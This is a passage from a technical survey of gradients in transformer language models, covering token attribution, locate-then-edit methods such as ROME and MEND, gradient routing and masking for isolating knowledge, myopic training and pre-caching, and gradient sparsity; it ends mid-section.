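| Share of gradient in this prompt | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average share over many prompts | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Difference | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Ratio | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.89 |

The correction shows that the middle token has five times its usual share, which helps identify what is special about this prompt. But the last token may still matter most to the prediction. In the blank-out check by Herasimchyk and colleagues, the average gradient profile closely matched the average effect of removing tokens. Much of the common profile therefore seems to reflect real influence, and subtracting it would remove that influence from the explanation.

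No one seems to have published a test of whether subtracting a position profile makes token scores more faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports that a step called modality centering improved scores in models that read both images and text, but that step concerns the type of input, not its position. A fair test would have to compare deletions at the same position in different prompts. Otherwise, the uncorrected scores could do well just by being highest for the last few tokens every time.

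## Whether the gradient shows where to edit a model

To change a model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" from "Barcelona" to "Paris", someone has to choose which weights to edit. Localised editing finds the layers and positions with the highest attribution scores for "Barcelona" and edits the weights in those layers, aiming to replace that fact without changing anything else. This assumes that attribution scores show where the model stores a fact, and that the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. Most tests of these assumptions have used causal effects instead of gradients.

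### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researcher saves every hidden state. The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one of the saved hidden states. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information needed for the prediction.

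In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. The recovery also peaked at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, just before the model makes its prediction.

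This map only partly matches Katz and colleagues' map of error vectors for the same model. In their map, the peak at the last token was well below the top layers.

Meng and colleagues then tested their map with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value vector when given a key vector. (These keys and values have nothing to do with attention.) To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, ROME changes the matrix $W$ to

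$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The key is the input to this matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. ROME finds the value by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output at that position that makes the new answer likely, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Lionel Messi is a". ROME uses the gradient of a loss on the answer to choose what to write, but it uses causal tracing to choose where.

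ROME's update is an outer product, like one position's term in an ordinary weight gradient, but it includes the factor $C^{-1}$, which makes the update smaller along directions that many other texts use. Suppose the key is (1, 1), another text has the key (1, 0), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. An update along the key itself would give the other text half of the intended change, while ROME's gives it a tenth.

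Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on CounterFact. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, both on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it. It also shows how often the model still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
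|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Knowledge Neurons is the only method here that uses gradient attribution to choose what to edit, and its edits hardly changed the model's answers. But it also changes weights differently from the other methods, by adding scaled token embeddings to the weights of a few neurons, so its choice of neurons may not be why the edits had so little effect.

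ROME edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had shown the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there.

### Editing with the gradient itself

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a method that starts from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient and learns to improve it. The user chooses beforehand which matrices can be edited, for example those in the last few layers.

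A network that maps one full gradient matrix to another would be enormous. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, even a linear map to a rank-one update would need about two trillion parameters. MEND avoids this by working on the rank-one pieces. For each position, a small network takes the layer's input $u_i$ and the error vector $\delta_i$ and returns a new pair, $\tilde u_i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$. The edited matrix is

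$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\,\tilde u_i^\top,$$

with a learned step size $\alpha$. During training, the network sees many example edits. Its loss rewards the right answer to a rephrased question and penalises any change in predictions on unrelated text. The loss behind the gradient covers the whole answer, which may be several tokens long. Since the network can shrink or redirect any position's contribution, a large error vector at some position needn't lead to a large change in the weights.

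Katz and colleagues instead simplified the gradient. Their method, forward-pass shifting, relies on their finding that the error vector at the last token contains the target's embedding with a negative sign. It runs the model once on the prompt, with no backward pass, and records $x_n$, the input to one MLP layer's second matrix at the last token. It then adds a multiple of the outer product of $x_n$ and the embedding of the target, "Paris", to that matrix.

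The test used 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT2-xl. The scores are lower than in the previous table because the desired token has to be the model's top prediction, not just more likely than one alternative. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the update over several layers.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Fine-tuning layer 0 | 96.4% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
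| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| MEND | 71.4% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| MEMIT | 79.4% | 40.7% | 11.0% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% |
| Forward-pass shifting | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |

Forward-pass shifting changes the edited prompt as reliably as ROME but generalises much worse. Fine-tuning the same layer with the true gradient did only slightly better on paraphrases and about as badly on similar subjects, so the poor generalisation is probably not due to forward-pass shifting's crude approximation of the gradient.

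The choice of position explains this better. The hidden state at "for" depends on how the prompt is worded, so a paraphrase may produce quite a different input, and the edit may not take effect. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" ends in the same words and may produce a similar input, so the edit can change that answer too. At the subject's last token, the input depends mostly on the subject, which stays the same in a paraphrase but changes in a prompt about Ronaldo.

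But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because ROME also edits a different layer, averages its key over several contexts, corrects for common directions and optimises its value over many steps. Forward-pass shifting also doesn't edit where the gradient is largest. Katz and colleagues chose layer 35 of 48 by trying different layers and learning rates, and the error vectors at the last token peak at a lower layer. Fine-tuning layer 0, in the early part of the network where the subject's error vectors are large, generalised worst. A large error vector on one prompt doesn't mean that an edit there will generalise to other prompts.

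### The challenge from Hase and colleagues

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. If editing works because it changes the place where the model stores a fact, the relationship should also hold for individual facts. An edit to layer 6 should succeed more often for facts that causal tracing locates in layer 6 than for facts it locates in layer 18.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and scored each layer by its largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to edit the fact in each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

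In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Predictors of edit success | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

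The regression for ROME had little variation to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so the choice of layer may predict success mainly because edits to the last layer fail. The follow-up experiments address much of this weakness. Hase and colleagues added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tried four other goals: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy, and forcing the right answer despite a noisy subject. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and edit success was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise, the task most similar to causal tracing itself. The main result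 also held for GPT2-XL, for another dataset, and when success was measured on paraphrases.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition in layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing would then correctly show where the information is during a normal run, but not where it is easiest to replace.

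The evidence fits Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis better than the inference people drew from it. They had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, in which case it shouldn't matter for editing which middle layer a particular fact happens to be in. The conjecture doesn't explain why edits also succeed far outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues grant that causal tracing was useful for choosing which token position to edit, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than elsewhere, but they point out that nobody had tested this for individual facts.

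### Whether newer methods predict edit success

Later results mostly agree that the choice of layer matters but doesn't depend on the individual fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On most datasets the single layer was nearly as good. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 0.987 and the best layer for each fact scored 1.000. Among datasets with scores reported for every model, the largest gap was on WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, where the scores were 0.854 and 0.930. These gaps may exaggerate the value of choosing a layer for each fact, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results.

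To find a good layer without all these trial edits, Datta and colleagues combine gradients for the old and new answers over a sample of facts. They report that this method chooses better layers than causal tracing or SaLEM, an earlier gradient method. So gradients can help to choose a layer, at least when averaged over many facts, which is a more modest use than locating one fact from a single backward pass.

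In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined the opposite inference, that a component is responsible for a behaviour because editing it successfully changes that behaviour. They started from an earlier result in which adding vectors to 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. The earlier work chose these heads using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. With the original vectors, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones.

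This advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimised the changes. They trained a rank-one update to the output projections, restricted it to particular heads, and rewarded the model for preferring truthful answers. Updating sixteen random heads worked about as well as updating the chosen heads or all heads. Of the 24 heads they tested singly, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. The original vectors came from the same activation statistics that the probes used, which may be why those vectors worked better in the chosen heads. The experiment covers one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, but it shows that an edit can succeed in a place with no special role.

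### Side effects and realistic use

There is little evidence that localisation makes a method's edits safer. Datta and colleagues cite work in which tracing scores were poor predictors of how much an edit distorted a model's representations of people and things. If localisation did make edits safer, the method might still be worth using even if localisation didn't make them more successful.

Locate-then-edit methods can also fail in ways the usual tests miss. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives an example in which a model tends to produce the new answer even when the edit or the question contains "is not" instead of "is". This suggests that the edit created a shortcut to a word instead of changing what the model represents. Long sequences of edits cause more damage. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), MEMIT and two related methods ended with 0% accuracy on the question-answering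 dataset zsRE, both on the edited facts and on unrelated ones, where the unedited GPT2-XL had scored 24%. Neither result shows that the location caused the failure, since the same edits might have failed elsewhere too.

Ordinary fine-tuning edits models better than early comparisons suggested. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) traces fine-tuning's poor reputation to flaws in how researchers had implemented it. The corrected version, which tunes only part of the model, beat leading editing methods and handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. It still mattered which weights were tuned, but the researchers found the right ones by experiment.

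The most realistic test concerns AI agents that make mistakes during tasks. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained two small sets of added weights for each model on the same data, which combined an overseer's corrections with the model's own replies from episodes that needed no correction. One set came from ordinary fine-tuning. The other was confined to places suggested by an analysis of the model's internals and had at most a third as many trainable parameters. On models other than Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning passed every test in 9 of 10 runs, and the localised version usually didn't beat it. But in all three Qwen runs and one run with another model, ordinary fine-tuning damaged behaviour it should have preserved, for example by making the agent ask again for information it already had.

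Few people seem to edit facts this way in practice, perhaps because of such side effects. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) describes model editing as largely confined to research, with developers often putting more trust in systems that look facts up in an external store.

### Choosing where the gradient may go

Instead of searching a trained model for a piece of knowledge, one can decide during training which weights will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing the backward pass. Before adding up the gradients that reach a value $v$ from the values $u$ computed directly from it, gradient routing multiplies each of them by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the training example or token:

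$$\frac{\tilde\partial\ell}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial\ell}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a weight of 0 blocks it. The forward pass doesn't change. The usual losses are summed over positions.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model so that, wherever the next token was "California", gradient could pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", although the restriction applied only to "California". They call this absorption. Once the chosen part of the model has learned something useful for related text, it lowers the loss on that text too, which leaves less training pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing.

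The masks confine only some of a loss's effects, because they act on activations at particular positions. The loss on "California" can still send gradient to earlier positions through the attention layers above layer 18, and it updates weights there as usual.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate knowledge of virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed the gradients for 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The deletion raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and tried to restore the virology by training on two biology examples. The loss on the biology texts stayed 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving out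 the 20 routed tokens barely changed the result. The neurons had therefore held some knowledge that the rest of the model lacked, though most of the initial damage was easy to reverse.

### Masking the gradients of the weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, improved the method by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. Blocking the gradient at an activation also stops it from reaching lower layers, which disrupts their training. It also doesn't block the gradient of an MLP layer's second matrix, because that gradient depends on the activation's value and the error vector at the layer's output. The new version, selective gradient masking, runs the whole backward pass and then sets the unwanted weight gradients to zero.

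To isolate biology, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every block of a 254-million-parameter model. They then trained it on Wikipedia with these rules:

| Article | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole model | Reserved weights |
| A tenth of the other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| The rest | Whole model | All weights |

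The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero at the end.

They compared the result with two ways of filtering the data before training. Weak filtering removed biology articles, and strict filtering also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. RMU is a method meant to suppress knowledge after training. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to relearn biology, and how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on other topics.

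| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Cost on general topics | Cost on related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filtering | 325 | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filtering | 350 | −15% | 67% |
| RMU | 50 | – | – |

Filtering improved performance on general topics because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either kind of filtering, and it kept more knowledge of related sciences than strict filtering. But some of its resistance to relearning arose because the masked model was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues started relearning from filtered models whose loss on general topics was similar to the masked model's, the masked model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

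They had also hoped to get two models from one training run, one with biology and one without. With the strict masks, the model was 85% worse at biology even before they removed the reserved weights. Loosening the masks and reserving more neurons reduced this to 30%, but removing the weights then worked less well.

The advantage over filtering is greatest when some of the unwanted text has no label. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to isolate Spanish in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the remaining weights had learned only as much Spanish from this unlabelled text as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had just 64 million parameters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts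 the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. It reserves whole experts for hazardous text.

Shilov and colleagues also measured the gradients from Spanish text when no masks were active. Relative to the size of the weights, the reserved weights received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption would predict. The other weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. They learned very little Spanish from the unlabelled text, although the size of their gradients alone would suggest they should learn a good deal. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters more than their size.

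## What models lose when later losses cannot train earlier positions

Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient to control where a model learns something. Researchers have also blocked all gradient between positions to find out how much a model depends on later losses training the computation at earlier positions.

### The triangle of training gradients

For "Lionel Messi plays for", the ten terms of the training gradient form a triangular table with a row for each loss and a column for each position whose computation the losses train.

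| Loss on the prediction made at | Lionel | Messi | plays | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel | own loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messi | cross-position | own loss | 0 | 0 |
| plays | cross-position | cross-position | own loss | 0 |
| for | cross-position | cross-position | cross-position | own loss |

The loss on a single token gives one row of the table, and ordinary training sums all the rows. A text with 64 predictions has 2,080 terms, of which 2,016 link a loss to an earlier position, though many of these may be tiny.

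If the hidden state at "Messi" contains something that "for" uses, the model could have learned to put it there from the own-loss term at "Messi" or from the cross-position terms below it. Wu and colleagues name two hypotheses. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that only later predictions need, perhaps making the current prediction worse. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

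Knowing that the text is about football helps to predict both "plays" and a club two words later, so that knowledge could be a breadcrumb. The name of Messi's club barely helps to predict "plays", so if the model retrieves the name at "Messi", that looks like pre-caching.

### Myopic training

To test the hypotheses, Wu and colleagues train models with only the own-loss terms, which they call myopic training. Whenever a position attends to an earlier one, the attention layer uses a detached copy of the earlier hidden state. The copy contains the same numbers, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. If $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for this operation, the keys and values that position $j$ reads from an earlier position $i$ are

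$$\tilde k_i=\mathrm{sg}(h_i)\,W_K,\qquad \tilde v_i=\mathrm{sg}(h_i)\,W_V .$$

Position $j$ computes its own key and value from $h_j$ without detaching it, and the forward pass doesn't change.

The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are outside the detached part, so the loss at "for" still trains the key and value weights applied to "Messi", and a head can learn what to read from earlier positions. But no gradient enters the hidden state at "Messi", so this loss can't train the lower layers to put something useful there.

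Myopic training aims for weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_j\ell_j(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta),$$

where the last argument is the copy of the weights at position $j$ and the others are the copies at earlier positions. Averaged over positions, the computation is then the best possible for the current prediction, given a fixed past. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to such a solution under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

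The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the myopic model and an ordinary one. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap.

### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues first designed a task in which pre-caching should help. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the model has to output $x_n$. If it is on, the answer is

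$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

A two-layer model can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as each number arrives, then add up the ten stored values in the second. But the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers in a single layer.

The table shows the error on this task, divided by $p$. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26.

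| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Own losses only | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero. Models trained with the full gradient learned to prepare the sines even at $p=0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Linear probes could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state at position $n$ after the first layer.

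Myopic training also made models worse at multiplication. GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. In another test, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten digits. The longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. An ordinary model can learn to use the padding positions for intermediate steps, because later losses train the computation there. A myopic model is trained at those positions only to predict another zero. The longer input may also make it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits.

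### The gap in language models

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Current position trained separately, with past states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |

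Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Most of the benefit of context therefore doesn't require the cross-position gradient, at least in this small model. The myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to read, and a higher loss after that.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size, which suggests that larger models do more pre-caching.

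The Pythia experiment may understate the gaps. Its models started from ordinary checkpoints, so they had already learned from the full gradient what to prepare for later positions, and fine-tuning on 10 million sequences may not have removed all of this. The largest model also trained on batches of 64 sequences and the smallest on batches of 512, so the largest took eight times as many steps, though at a lower learning rate. The gaps may therefore grow with model size partly because fine-tuning moved the models different distances from their starting points.

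The 64-token limit may have kept the gap small in both experiments. In a text of several thousand tokens, many more later losses could train each position, and there are more chances for preparation to help with later predictions.

### Why a small gap can hide a large gradient

The myopia gap is the net effect of two opposing changes in loss. Removing the cross-position gradient lets training fit each position to its own prediction, which lowers the loss, but later positions no longer receive the information that earlier ones would have prepared, which raises it. A gap of 0.12 could come from a decrease of 0.50 and an increase of 0.62, or from a decrease of 0.01 and an increase of 0.13. In the first case, the ordinary model would be devoting a lot of its capacity to later predictions.

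The last row of the GPT-2 table makes the first case less likely. In that row, a second model makes the current prediction using past states from the ordinary model, so it doesn't have to prepare information for later positions. This improved the loss by only 0.02, which suggests that such preparation does little harm to the ordinary GPT-2's current predictions.

Even this doesn't show that the cross-position gradient is small, since breadcrumbs are compatible with a large one. For example, the losses at "Messi" and "for" might both train the computation at "Messi" to represent football. Both gradients may be large, but blocking the one from "for" would do little harm because the loss at "Messi" trains the same feature.

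A large cross-position gradient late in training may show only that it is balancing the own-loss gradient. At a minimum of the summed loss, the total gradient is zero, so the own-loss and cross-position parts must be equal in size and opposite in direction.

Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the weight gradient in checkpoints from throughout Pythia-410M's training. The own-loss part consistently had the larger norm. But they count the key and value weights applied to a past state as part of the current position's computation. Assigning those weights to the earlier position instead would move some of the gradient to the cross-position part.

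### Features with no immediate use

Hidden states often contain information that the next prediction doesn't need. The cross-position gradient can explain this, but in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another cause, which they call circuit sharing. All positions use the same weights, so a feature that helps predict the next token at one position may also appear at positions where it has no immediate use.

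To separate these causes, they choose one hidden state and compute the weight gradient twice, once normally and once with that state detached. The difference is the part of the gradient that passes through the state. They call this part direct if it comes from the position's own loss and pre-cached if it comes from later losses. The gradient that remains after detaching the state is the shared part.

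In one of their tasks, the first ten symbols are random, and the next ten come from the symbols that most often followed "A" in the first half. A model can solve this with two attention layers. The first marks every position that follows an "A", and the second collects the symbols at the marked positions. The marks don't help predict the random symbols, and none of the myopic models learned the task.

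The results were more mixed for a model of the board game Othello, which learned to predict legal moves from random games. Its hidden states also represent squares that have no effect on the next legal moves. Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run with the same random seed and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean movement towards that form.

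| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Own loss | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later losses | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Later losses helped the model represent the irrelevant squares, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. A feature with no immediate use is therefore not enough to establish pre-caching. These results come from a single small model and a sample of squares and turns.

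Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on 64-token pieces of children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as large as GPT-2's. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the myopic models learned simple syntax without the cross-position gradient. Later losses more clearly influenced a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

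The larger gap may come partly from a stricter version of myopic training. Rofin and colleagues describe detaching the past keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues detach only the hidden states used to compute them. In Rofin and colleagues' version, the loss at "for" can't train the key and value weights on what they extract from "Messi". The model then loses some of its training in how to read the past, as well as the training of earlier positions to prepare for later ones. The story models were also tiny and trained for only 1,000 steps, which may have contributed to the gap.

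### Whether look-ahead comes from pre-caching

Researchers can often predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state. Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains this in Gemma 2 2B, a model too expensive to retrain. They removed features one at a time and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the prediction at the feature's own position. A high ratio suggests that later losses do more than that position's own loss to maintain the feature.

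Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a hidden state. The maps relied less on features with high ratios than on features with low ones. They consider this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

The result is weaker evidence about whether the model prepares for later predictions in other ways. A linear map can use a feature only if the feature helps predict a later token without further computation. In the synthetic task, the model clearly pre-caches the sines, but each sine is only one of ten terms in a later answer. The ratios also describe a trained model, and linking them to training gradients requires assuming that the model fits its data perfectly.

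### Separate positions for prediction and preparation

If a position's own loss and later losses compete to shape the same hidden state, giving each its own state should help. Monea and colleagues insert an extra token after every ordinary one and have the model predict the next token there. Later positions can attend to the extra token only within a window of 64 tokens, so the ordinary tokens must carry information over longer distances. Both kinds of token use the same weights.

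With contexts of 4,096 tokens, this lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion. Much of the improvement came from the extra computation. Using the extra token both to make the prediction and to carry the long-range information, as a control, lowered the loss by 0.021 and 0.048 at those two sizes. Separating the two roles lowered it by about another 0.02 at every size tested.

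To see whether the design redirects the gradient, Monea and colleagues measured single-token losses. For the computation at position $i$ and the loss $k$ steps later, they calculated

$$r(i,k)=\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{i+k}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i\|},$$

leaving out the decoding matrix. At every distance up to 512 steps, this ratio was higher at the ordinary tokens than in a standard model, and lower at the extra tokens. However, the immediate loss now reaches the ordinary token only through attention from the extra one. This may shrink the denominator, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that later losses send more gradient.

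An experiment on the trained models gives better evidence that they learned to carry useful information in the ordinary tokens. Limiting their long-range states to the last 64 tokens raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as in the control model.

### Scoring a token as label and as context

The same distinction can help choose which tokens to train on. In "Lionel Messi plays for", the token "Messi" is the label for the prediction made at "Lionel" and part of the context for the predictions after it. Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, score both roles. The label score compares the gradient of the token's own loss with the gradient on held-out examples of the target task. The context score does the same for the gradient that later losses send through the token's position.

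AlphaToken saves computation by following only the value path through a single attention step, in the last three layers and from at most the next 32 tokens. It also estimates whether training on a token would preserve the model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning then uses only the losses on the highest-scoring half of the tokens.

The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B fine-tuned on programming. The overall score is the average of the other two.

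| Scores used to select tokens | General ability | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and context | 50.26 | 62.15 | 56.21 |
| Label only | 50.38 | 59.06 | 54.72 |
| Context only | 49.54 | 56.34 | 52.94 |
| No selection | 45.20 | 58.79 | 52.00 |

Adding the context score improved programming by about three points and hardly changed general ability. But the method doesn't test what happens without the cross-position gradient. The context score sums part of a column in the triangular table, while dropping a token's loss removes a row. If AlphaToken drops the loss on "Messi", any later losses it keeps still train the computation at that position. The improvement suggests that tokens with useful effects as context are also good labels to train on. Measuring the value of the cross-position gradient would require training on the same selected tokens with and without detaching the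 past hidden states.

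## When part of the gradient can be dropped

AlphaToken leaves out the losses on some tokens. Other methods leave out part of the backward pass, which saves memory or time. Researchers often justify this by calling the gradient sparse, but they use "sparse" for at least five different claims.

### Five kinds of sparsity

| Claim | A case where it holds | What may still be dense |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture forces exact zeros | For the loss at "for", the last MLP layer's error vectors at the three earlier words | The weight gradient, which one position can fill completely |
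| A few positions have most of the gradient | Lee's CT scan prompt, where one image token held 54% of the squared length | The weight gradient, for the same reason |
| The weight gradient has low rank | For the loss at "for", one head's value matrix in the last attention layer | The positions, since the head may attend to all of them |
| A few components have large effects | The heads in a small circuit | The gradient, which can be large at components whose removal hardly matters |
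| A few parameters have large gradients or updates | Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | The rank of the update, which can be nearly full |

A matrix's rank is different from its number of nonzero entries. A 4 × 4 identity matrix has rank 4 but only 4 nonzero entries, while a 4 × 4 matrix of ones has rank 1 and 16 nonzero entries. The gradient from a single position is more like the matrix of ones, because it is the outer product of the input and error vectors. Unless one of those vectors contains zeros, the position changes every weight in the matrix.

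### The effective number of positions

To measure how concentrated a position profile is, let $g_i$ be the gradient size at position $i$ and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i g_i\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

This effective number is $n$ when $n$ positions share the gradient equally, and 1 when one position has all of it. For the two-layer profile of "Lionel Messi plays for", with sizes 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391, the sum is 1 and the sum of squares is 0.281. The effective number is about 3.6 out of 4, so this gradient is not sparse over positions. With eight layers and the same mixing in each, the sizes are 0.793, 0.136, 0.047 and 0.023, and the effective number drops to 1.5.

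The result also depends on how it is calculated. Using squared sizes instead of sizes lowers the two-layer figure from 3.6 to 2.7. Summing the losses at all four positions gives 2.9, if none of the gradients cancel.

Even when the effective number is low, the positions outside the largest few can hold much of the gradient. Suppose one position has half of the gradient and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The effective number is about 4, but keeping only the four largest positions would drop almost half of the gradient.

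### Training through a few tokens

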